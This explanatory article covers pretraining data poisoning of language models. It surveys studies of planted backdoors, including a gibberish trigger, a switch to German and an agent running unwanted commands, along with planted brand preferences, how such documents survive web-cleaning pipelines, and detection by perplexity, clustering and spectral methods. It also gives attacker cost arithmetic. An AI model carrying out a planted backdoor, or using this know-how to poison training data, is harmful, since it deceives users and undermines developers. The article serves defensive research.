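# Screening pretraining data for poisoned documents and tracing bad outputs back to them

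## What is a poisoned training document, and why look for it in the data?

Data poisoning means planting text in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. Each planted text is a poisoned document. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are an obvious target because they learn mostly from the public web, where almost anyone can write. A developer can look for poison in the finished model or in the data. There are three ways to examine the data: filtering documents before training, checking where they came from, and tracing a bad output back to the documents that caused it.

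### From web page to assistant

Most training text comes from web crawls, in which automated programs visit web pages and save copies. The best-known archive belongs to the nonprofit Common Crawl. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month. Raw pages are full of menus, adverts and duplicates, so developers run them through a curation pipeline, a fixed sequence of extraction, filtering and deduplication. The resulting corpus typically holds between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

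Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to better predict each next token in the corpus. The resulting model can continue any passage but makes a poor assistant. To fix that, developers post-train the model. They fine-tune it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and often train it on tasks that a program can grade.

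The Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for every stage of training its Olmo 3 family of models, so we can compare the sizes of the stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe drawing up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining from a pool of 9 trillion. The models then trained on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, followed by 50 to 100 billion tokens of long documents, before post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter version, everything before post-training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. A developer who finds poison after that may have to repeat those weeks of training.

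Few models are this open. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) divides models into proprietary ones, open-weight ones (anyone can download the model, but the training data stays private) and those whose makers release everything. Outsiders can check the training data only for models in the last group.

### What a poisoner may want

One aim of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German after three invented Latin-sounding words.

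Poisoning can instill a false belief or a brand preference that appears without a trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models to say that HP printers are better than Epson printers and that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Anyone who asks about either comparison gets the slanted answer.

The third aim is simply a worse model. The usual yardstick here is perplexity, roughly the inverse of the probability that a model gives to the average token, so that a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a probability of about 1%. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text:

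Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

The constants C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. General damage grows with the *share* of bad text, and Halder and colleagues used larger shares than backdoor studies do. An attacker with a few hundred documents has little hope of lowering a model's overall quality, but a better chance of planting a backdoor.

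### How many documents it takes

Before 2024, most experiments on poisoning large language models planted the poison in post-training data, because pretraining a model just to poison it is expensive. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, assuming an attacker controlled 0.1% of the tokens. They then post-trained every model on clean data to make it a chatbot. They tried four attacks. Three aimed to change what the model did after a trigger: produce gibberish, repeat the prompt word for word (which could leak private instructions), or comply with harmful requests. The fourth aimed to instill false beliefs without a trigger.

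Three of the four lasted through post-training. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest and worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Ordinary safety training overwrote the fourth, compliance with harmful requests, although the trigger still made the models ramble. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the share of poisoned tokens for the gibberish backdoor alone and found that it persisted at 0.001%, or one token in every hundred thousand.

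Expressing those figures as percentages makes poisoning look harder than it is. One tenth of a percent of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. If attackers needed a fixed share of the corpus, a larger corpus would be harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that assumption. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest model read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. Each poisoned document contained the opening of a real document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They also trained models on half and double the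 usual amount of text and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

To score the attack, they had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Text is visibly broken when perplexity rises by 50. At every model size, the rise passed 200 with 250 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

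Souly and colleagues found the same with the German backdoor when they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on the amount of clean text between them. The same was true of fine-tuning when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

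The study's limits affect how widely the figure of 250 applies. Both pretraining backdoors were simple, chosen because they can be measured without post-training. No model exceeded 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says in its account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The researchers also did not put their models through realistic post-training. In one small trial, they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor nearly disappeared. That is encouraging, but those examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to target.

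In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more practical backdoor in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It makes an AI agent run an unwanted command on the user's computer. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived a complete and clean post-training pipeline, and it was stronger in larger models. But when they used only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the command appeared on fewer than 2% of triggered prompts, in a single run. So 250 documents are enough to plant a crude backdoor in a freshly pretrained model, but a behaviour that has to survive post-training may need many more.

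Brand preferences seemed even more fragile in one test. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) shifted a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preferences by 19 percentage points by poisoning 0.1% of its training data. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the shift to 2.6 points, though their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect. Zhang and colleagues had found that beliefs lasted in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups used different fine-tuning data, and Graf and colleagues tested only three brand pairs, compared with Zhang and colleagues' hundred comparisons, so it is unclear which result better predicts how a commercial model would behave.

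### Why test scores do not show it

Developers judge a new model mainly by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. No benchmark question contains the attacker's trigger, so benchmarks don't activate the backdoor. A tester would need to guess the trigger almost exactly. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that only resembled the trigger, their models mostly kept responding in English, which means the backdoor usually did not activate.

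Poisoning barely changed the models' benchmark scores. On eight standard benchmarks, the backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one, with four scores higher, three lower and one unchanged. The 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% after poisoned pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model. Zhang and colleagues could not tell models poisoned to produce gibberish from clean ones when the trigger was absent.

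A planted belief has no trigger, but benchmarks are still unlikely to catch it. A benchmark would have to include the exact comparison the attacker chose, and even then one wrong answer about printers would barely change a score based on thousands of questions. Of the three aims, only general degradation shows up reliably in test scores, and it requires the most poison.

### What each check on the data needs

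To poison pretraining, an attacker has to get text into the corpus, and has to choose that text before the defender examines it. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. The defender benefits from this advantage only if it has a method for finding poisoned documents.

**Filtering** needs only the text. A filter checks each document, usually on its own, and drops or flags the suspicious ones before training starts. Its true positive rate is the share of poisoned documents it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean documents it flags.

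The gibberish experiment shows roughly how good these rates must be. The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, so if an attacker plants N documents, a filter is safe if it removes at least 1 − 100/N of them, leaving no more than 100. For 250 documents that is 60%, but an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. The filter must catch 90% of 1,000 documents, or 99% of 10,000.

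If the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus consisted of documents of about 1,000 tokens, it would contain about 260 million of them. A screen with a false positive rate of only 0.1% would then flag 260,000 clean documents, roughly a thousand for each of the 250 poisoned ones. A developer could tolerate losing that many documents, but there would be too many for people to read.

**Provenance** is the record of where a document came from, who could write to it and whether it has changed since. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where strangers can post without logging in, and comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls to find newly added text. These checks also run before training, and they don't depend on how the poisoned text is worded, which helps against attackers who buy expired domains or time their edits to Wikipedia. They work only if someone recorded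 the provenance when the data was collected, because it can't be recovered from plain text stripped of its address and date.

**Training-data attribution** starts from a model's output and estimates how much each training document contributed to it, giving every document an influence score. The developer needs the trained model, the corpus and a known bad output, so attribution can begin only after training, once somebody has noticed a problem. It cannot find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. If the scores are right, the developer can identify which documents to remove before the next training run, and perhaps which source they came from.

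### Conspicuous and benign-looking poison

How well a filter works depends mainly on how the poison is written. Conspicuous poison contains features that ordinary web text lacks, such as strings of random characters or speaker labels from a chatbot conversation in the middle of a web page. Benign-looking poison resembles ordinary, harmless text, so people and filters can both miss it. Examples include a product comparison that favours one brand and a false medical claim in the style of a health article.

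Zhang and colleagues thought a perplexity filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns very low probability, might catch their gibberish documents, and a toxicity filter might catch some of the harmful conversations. They expected the brand comparisons and false facts to pass most filters because these were written in plain English and contained none of the junk text that filters target. They did not run the filters to test this.

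Poisoned text can work without conspicuous formatting, though its effect may be less likely to survive fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues wrote brand claims in three formats: a conversation between "User" and "Assistant", a question and answer marked Q and A, and bare text with no labels. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, before any fine-tuning, these shifted the preference by 19.0, 19.3 and 18.2 points respectively. After fine-tuning, the bare text had no effect, while the two labelled formats each kept a little over two points.

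Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Their benign-looking documents, written as changelogs, forum answers and manual pages, stated the link between trigger and behaviour as fact. After post-training, these worked far better than chat transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Graf and colleagues' bare text was still a question followed by its answer, only without the labels, whereas Hu and colleagues wrote varied prose that stated a rule. Clean post-training changes how a model answers, but it may not remove a rule the model has learned as fact.

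By this standard, the documents behind the 250 figure were about as easy to spot as poisoned documents can be, because they contained hundreds of random tokens in a row. Even if a filter caught all of them, that would not be evidence that it could catch a poisoned forum answer written in good English.

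## How much poison survives the ordinary cleaning of web text?

A poisoned document has to get through the same curation steps as any other web page, although developers did not design those steps to catch poison. Two studies from 2026 measured how often poisoned documents get through. One simulated an attack through the comment sections of ordinary websites. The other ran the output of sabotage tools already operating on the web through copies of the best-known public pipelines.

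### What the cleaning steps remove

A crawler saves each page as HTML code, which mixes the article with menus, cookie notices and scripts. The first cleaning step, text extraction, keeps the main text and discards the rest. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens, was built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Common Crawl supplies plain-text versions of its pages, but they contained so much menu text that models trained on them did worse than models trained on text from a dedicated extraction program.

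Language identification comes next in many pipelines. FineWeb keeps a page if a small classifier gives English a probability of at least 0.65, and about 40% of crawled pages pass, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). C4, an older and widely used corpus made from a single 2019 crawl, used a threshold of 0.99.

Cleaning pipelines also apply rules of thumb that a program can check by counting. The Olmo 3 pipeline of Ettinger and colleagues drops pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols, too few letters, a lot of internal repetition or common spam phrases. Together with the language check, these rules cut 252.6 billion pages to 38.8 billion. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists the blunter rules used for C4, which deleted every line that did not end in closing punctuation, every document with fewer than five sentences, and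 every document containing a word from a list of obscenities.

How developers choose such rules affects how much poison survives. Penedo and colleagues found that C4's punctuation rule raised one benchmark score more than any of its other rules but also deleted about 30% of the text, so they looked for rules that deleted less. They compared two versions of the same 2013 crawl, one of which produced better models, on more than 50 statistics, and set thresholds where the worse version had more pages. One of the resulting rules drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. They kept a rule if it raised the benchmark scores of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and did not check whether the pages that passed were true.

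Deduplication removes the most of what is left. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, deleting exact copies cut the 38.8 billion pages to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. To find near-copies, developers commonly use a method named MinHash. It splits each page into overlapping runs of a few words (five in FineWeb) and computes a set of numerical fingerprints from them. Two pages agree on any one fingerprint with probability *s*, the share of their combined word runs that appears in both. FineWeb uses 112 fingerprints in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight agree in at least one group:

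P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

That is 77% for pages with an overlap of three quarters, but only 5% for pages with an overlap of half. Deduplication therefore works against an attacker who pastes the same text everywhere, but hardly at all against one who has a language model write a new version each time. It could even help an attacker who adds a few lines to an old page, because Ettinger and colleagues keep the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-copies, which would be the altered version.

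The last step is a learned quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. The best-known one comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024). Its examples of good text were 100,000 items from a collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots, plus questions and their top-voted answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Its examples of bad text were ordinary web pages. Ettinger and colleagues used the same method but added chatbot conversations to the good examples. For FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus of educational pages, Penedo and colleagues had a language model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades, and kept pages that scored at least 3.

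A DCLM-style score mostly reflects how much a page looks like an answered question. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that such a classifier may give news articles low scores simply because its good examples contain hardly any. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the DCLM classifier ranked every sampled question from two standard benchmarks in the top 5% of documents, so keeping only that 5% would make each question about 20 times as common in the corpus. A page of planted questions and answers has the same format, so filtering might make it more common too.

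### Following a planted comment into the corpus

Graf and colleagues, who trained the models with planted brand preferences, also asked how much text posted by a stranger reaches a finished corpus. Their analysis, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can add text to a crawled page. P(captured) is the chance that the added text is still there after crawling and extraction, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the remaining filters.

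To estimate the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They did not post anything on real websites. Instead they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the extraction program and filters that Ettinger and colleagues had published. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the language check, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, which makes 5.5% overall. Deduplication made no difference. So:

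0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who tried pages at random would succeed on about 0.13% of them, so they would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus.

Most of those tries take almost no effort, because 96.6% of the pages have nowhere to post a comment. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)). Posting only on English pages would reduce that number further, since the language check's 40.4% pass rate is close to the share of crawled pages that are in English.

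Other factors make the attack harder than the estimate implies. In a larger count from the same crawl, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to try more of them, about 820,000. It is also impossible to tell from a saved page whether the site blocks bots, as Graf and colleagues acknowledge. And the target of 250 comes from the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a 37-word comment has perhaps 50. It seems doubtful that 250 comments that short could plant a backdoor, and Graf and colleagues did not test whether they could.

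Planted comments had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. A quality filter scores the whole page, so a short comment under a travel article mostly passes or fails with the article. This would also explain why the survival rate did not significantly improve when the researchers had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived. One page that passed scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic, even though it contained a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia.

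### Adverts and rewritten pages

HalfLife rules out adverts as a way to poison the crawl, because the chance that their text is captured is practically zero. They look like an even easier way to put text on other people's pages, since anyone can buy them through an automated exchange. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advert slots in the crawl and found no text adverts. In the saved HTML, 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills only when it runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl does not run scripts. They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. This filled most of the slots, but 76% held a frame from another website, whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. About 6% contained plain text, all of it either topic links generated by Google or stray code, and none of it from an advertiser.

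Some developers add a step to the standard pipelines by having a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose and training on the result. To test how much poison survives this step, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds, each in at least 250 pages that had passed every filter, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters after a trigger survived in 1.2% of pages, and word-for-word repetition of the prompt in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but the trigger meant to set them off survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%.

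Rewriting should therefore prevent most backdoors that use an odd-looking trigger, because the model has to see the trigger and the behaviour together to learn the link. It is a poor defence against a planted opinion, because a good paraphrase preserves the opinion.

### What the planted comments did to models

Once poisoned text is in the corpus, it must still affect the trained model for the attack to work. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, mixing in comparisons that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples. They measured bias by how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table gives the shift from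 that baseline, in percentage points, for the lowest and highest shares of poisoned tokens.

| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.1% poison | Fine-tuned, 0.001% poison | Fine-tuned, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
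| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the bias is clear at every model size. At the lowest share, it also grows with model size, from 3 points to 11. Larger models could be easier to poison, but the number of planted comparisons alone might explain the rise. Larger models were trained on more text, so at a fixed share the largest was trained on 20 times as many planted comparisons as the smallest. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share.

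After fine-tuning, the two largest models still showed a shift of about one to three points at every share of poison. With only 20 test comparisons for each pair of brands, differences of that size may be noise. For the largest model, even the lowest share comes to about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. That is a lot for a comment campaign, and fine-tuning still removed most of the effect.

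### Poison already on the web

HalfLife is a simulation, but people who oppose AI already use tools that serve poison to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA research centre in Germany, followed the output of three of these tools.

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty text and code. When it launched, its makers said on its website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to the service, which produces something new each time. Nepenthes and Iocaine are traps meant to waste crawlers' time in an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes fills its pages using a Markov generator, a simple program that picks each word based on what tends to follow the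 words before it, so the text reads like English for half a sentence at a time. Iocaine's pages contain little more than titles and links.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, about half of them code. Three annotators read 322 of the responses and looked for invented or misused programming functions, false statements and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One typical document reports a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. The annotators agreed with one another far more than six language models agreed with them.

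For code, they reproduced the pipeline behind StarCoder2, a family of open code-generation models. It removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the audited code that passed, 65.2% was defective, barely less than before filtering, so the pipeline removed almost no code for being defective. But StarCoder2's pipeline takes its code from repositories, so someone would first have to upload Poison Fountain's output to one.

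The share of documents that survived cleaning differed greatly between pipelines. The table shows this share for each pipeline, with several kinds of genuine text for comparison.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes (generator trained on web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
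| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages from the finished FineWeb corpus | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb and C4 more often than the average crawled page, but only because most crawled pages are not in English. Of the English pages, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. So FineWeb removes Poison Fountain's text more often than ordinary English pages, while C4 removes both at about the same rate.

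FineWeb's pipeline removes Poison Fountain text without detecting the errors in it. A single rule, which requires most "words" on a page to contain at least one letter, accounts for 97% of the removals. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removes real documentation even more often. DCLM's low survival rate is also weak evidence of detection, because that pipeline rejected nearly 99% of the pages in the finished FineWeb corpus too.

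Crawler traps show most clearly how much survival depends on layout. FineWeb kept 69.1% of the pages from one blogger's home-made trap, ten times the rate for Nepenthes, although both traps fill their pages with Markov text. To find out why, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the blogger's page format, filled every version with nonsense generated from nineteenth-century scientific prose, and changed one feature at a time. FineWeb kept 91.9% of the pages when each paragraph ended in a full stop but only 16.4% when the full stops were removed, probably because of a rule Penedo and colleagues introduced against pages where few lines end in punctuation. Shortening the paragraphs cut survival to 0.3%, and adding symbols cut it to zero.

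C4's filters passed only about half of the version with full stops. They rejected the rest because the Victorian source discussed sexual selection and so contained words on C4's list of forbidden words.

Some of this material has already reached real corpora. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites run by the makers of such tools: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. FineWeb's crawls end in mid-2025, so of these three sites only Nepenthes could have got into it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the part of FineWeb drawn from two crawls that had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and found one of them. The page includes a nonsensical sentence about the Red Sox and the population of Las Vegas, and FineWeb's classifier gave it a 98.5% probability of being English. One page in 36 (2.8%) is close to the 3.0%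 of archived Nepenthes pages that passed their copy of the pipeline, which is some reassurance that the other survival rates are realistic.

### Form, truth and intent

Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain or the crawler traps harm a model, so they might be a special case. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested three published sets of poison that are known to work, comparing each document with its clean original. The first set contains film reviews with a rare trigger word, designed to attack a program that classifies reviews. The second contains code written to make a programming assistant suggest insecure code. The third contains conversations in which a trigger unlocks harmful answers. All three were designed for fine-tuning data, which is usually shorter and tidier than web text.

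In every pipeline, the pass rates of each poisoned set and its clean counterpart differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. Sometimes the poisoned set passed at the higher rate. In the conversations, the attackers had replaced curt refusals with long, fluent harmful answers, and the rules favour longer documents. The three text pipelines removed none of the film reviews. A perplexity filter caught a few of them, but none of those pipelines includes one.

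Quality classifiers did no better than the rules, and in one respect they did worse, because they tended to score the poison higher than real web text. DCLM's classifier, applied directly, put 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave Poison Fountain a slightly higher average grade than FineWeb itself. Documentation-style prose looks educational, and neither classifier was trained to check facts.

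This fits with how developers chose the filters. They kept the ones that raised benchmark scores, and those were the filters that removed text in the wrong form, such as fragments, lists of keywords and pages of symbols. These filters stop crude poison such as pages of links, but a false statement can have the same form as a true one, and the attacker's purpose doesn't appear in the text. Both research groups therefore recommend looking at where a document came from.

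Both groups tested only public pipelines, and commercial ones may behave differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a commercial pipeline that does. Reflection found that the usual rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the mathematics, science and code pages in its final corpus, so it identified those pages first and filtered them separately. It also tested classifiers on a small set of hand-picked good and bad pages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, DCLM's scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's 0.52 and Reflection's own 0.91. A more accurate classifier may catch more nonsense. But the rule that removed most of Poison Fountain's text did so because the text looked technical, so a pipeline designed to keep technical pages might let more of it through.

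It is unclear whether that would matter, because Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the tools' output. Poison Fountain's makers want to make models worse in general. Halder and colleagues found that this kind of damage depends on the share of bad text in the corpus, and fourteen documents in six months of crawling is a negligible share.

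## Can statistics pick out poisoned documents as outliers?

Outlier detection scores every document by how unusual it is and removes those with the highest scores, whereas ordinary cleaning rules check the form of a page. The developer does not need to know what an attacker planted, but has to assume that it is unusual in some measurable way. Perplexity and word-frequency filters assume that poison is rare text. Clustering and spectral methods assume that poisoned documents form a separate group in a trained model's internal representations.

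### Rare text

To compute a document's perplexity, a language model gives each of its L tokens a probability based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ ln p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) )

Filtering by perplexity works only if poison is less fluent than ordinary text. Suppose ordinary prose has a perplexity of 10 and the model gives each random token a probability of one in 100,000. A document that is half prose and half random tokens then has a perplexity of 1,000. But perplexity averages over the whole document, so three random tokens in a 500-token page raise it only from 10 to 10.6. A perplexity filter should therefore catch documents like those of Souly and colleagues, which contain hundreds of random tokens, but miss an odd trigger of a few tokens on an otherwise normal page.

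Scoring parts of a document separately reduces this problem. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which deals with texts that a chatbot looks up while answering, splits each text in two. It then scores the text on the difference between the two parts' perplexities and on the higher of the two perplexities.

Perplexity did poorly in early tests, which used short film-review sentences and small models. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), the 9% of training sentences with the highest perplexity (622 sentences) included only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. Many genuine reviews scored high because their language was complex. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that finding 80% of the poison would require inspecting about 20,000 sentences.

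A related score is the model's loss on each example during training, which is high when the model predicts the example poorly. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a test on a 3-billion-parameter model whose fine-tuning data included 100 wrongly labelled, poisoned examples. Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poisoned ones. This works only early in training, because the model eventually learns the poisoned examples too, and their loss falls.

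Simple filters can still catch poison that was not designed to be stealthy, such as the pretraining poison in *Winter Soldier* (2025). An off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every piece of it as low quality. Fluent poison is harder to catch, and even Poison Fountain's faulty pages have low perplexity.

Word-frequency filters do not need a language model. For each word w, the developer compares its frequency in the new corpus with its frequency in a trusted reference corpus, such as an older crawl:

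r(w) = (share of words in the new corpus that are w) ÷ (share of words in the reference corpus that are w)

The developer adds a small number to each count to avoid dividing by zero, then flags documents containing words with a high ratio. An invented trigger word would have a very high ratio, but so would every new product name, username and misspelling, and a web corpus contains millions of those. The method would also miss a planted claim that Boeing is better than Airbus, because the claim contains no unusual words.

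### One poisoned document in four million

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. These rates are far better than any of the perplexity results above.

- Poisoned documents flagged: 0.90 × 250 = 225
- Clean documents flagged: 0.01 × 999,999,750 ≈ 10 million
- Poisoned documents left in the corpus: 25

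Only about one flagged document in 44,000 is poisoned. At a minute each, one person would need more than 80 working years to read all ten million flagged documents. Zhang and colleagues call checking documents by hand "virtually impossible" at this scale, so the developer would have to delete them all unread. That removes only 1% of the corpus, but it does more harm if the wrongly flagged documents are mainly one kind of writing. Zhang and colleagues warn that rule-based filters can erase marginalised people's experiences.

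Against 250 documents, this filter would work, since the 25 that are left are too few for the gibberish backdoor. But the attacker can make up for the losses. If a backdoor needs k documents to survive and the filter removes a share t of them, the attacker has to plant

N = k ÷ (1 − t)

If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant ten times as many, or 2,500 to leave 250 in the corpus. They would still make up only 0.00025% of it. Writing them with a language model costs almost nothing, but finding places to post them takes more work. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to post about 63,000 comments to get 2,500 into the corpus.

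This arithmetic assumes that the attack depends on the number of surviving documents. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) gives an example from fine-tuning, where poisoned examples taught an 8-billion-parameter model to answer a user named Michael in German. The attack worked with 500 poisoned examples mixed into 100,000 clean ones, but failed with 400. A filter that caught 20% of the 500 would have prevented the attack, but an attacker could have got around it by planting 625 so that 500 remained.

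An attacker who plants ten times as many documents makes them easier to find if the defender compares documents with one another, because they form a larger group of similar texts.

### Looking for a group

Activation clustering looks for such a group inside a trained classifier, a model that sorts inputs into labelled categories. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a classifier gives poisoned examples the attacker's label for a different reason than it gives clean examples the same label. The developer trains the classifier on the untrusted data, runs every training example through it, and records the activations, the numbers produced by the network's last hidden layer. The developer then separates the examples by label, compresses each one's activations to ten numbers, and uses k-means, a standard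 algorithm, to divide each label's examples into two clusters.

K-means always produces two clusters, whether or not there is any poison, so the developer still has to judge whether one of them is suspicious. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the examples under a clean label split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while those under a poisoned label usually split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. They also tried a slower but more reliable check, which was to retrain the model without the suspicious cluster and have the new model classify it. The new model mostly gave clean examples their existing label and poisoned examples the label they had before the attacker changed it.

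In a test on text, Chen and colleagues added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them as negative, so that about 10% of the negative reviews were poisoned. Clustering perfectly separated the 479 poisoned reviews from the 4,798 clean ones. The most characteristic words of the poisoned group included the trigger, along with "good" and "fun", which are strange words to find in negative reviews. Word frequencies are much more informative after clustering has narrowed the search to a few hundred texts.

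Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start from a trained classifier's internal representation of each example, R(x), which is a long list of numbers. For each label, the developer does the following:

1. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, R̄, from each one.
2. Find the top singular vector v, the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
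3. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the most poison the developer expects, and retrain.

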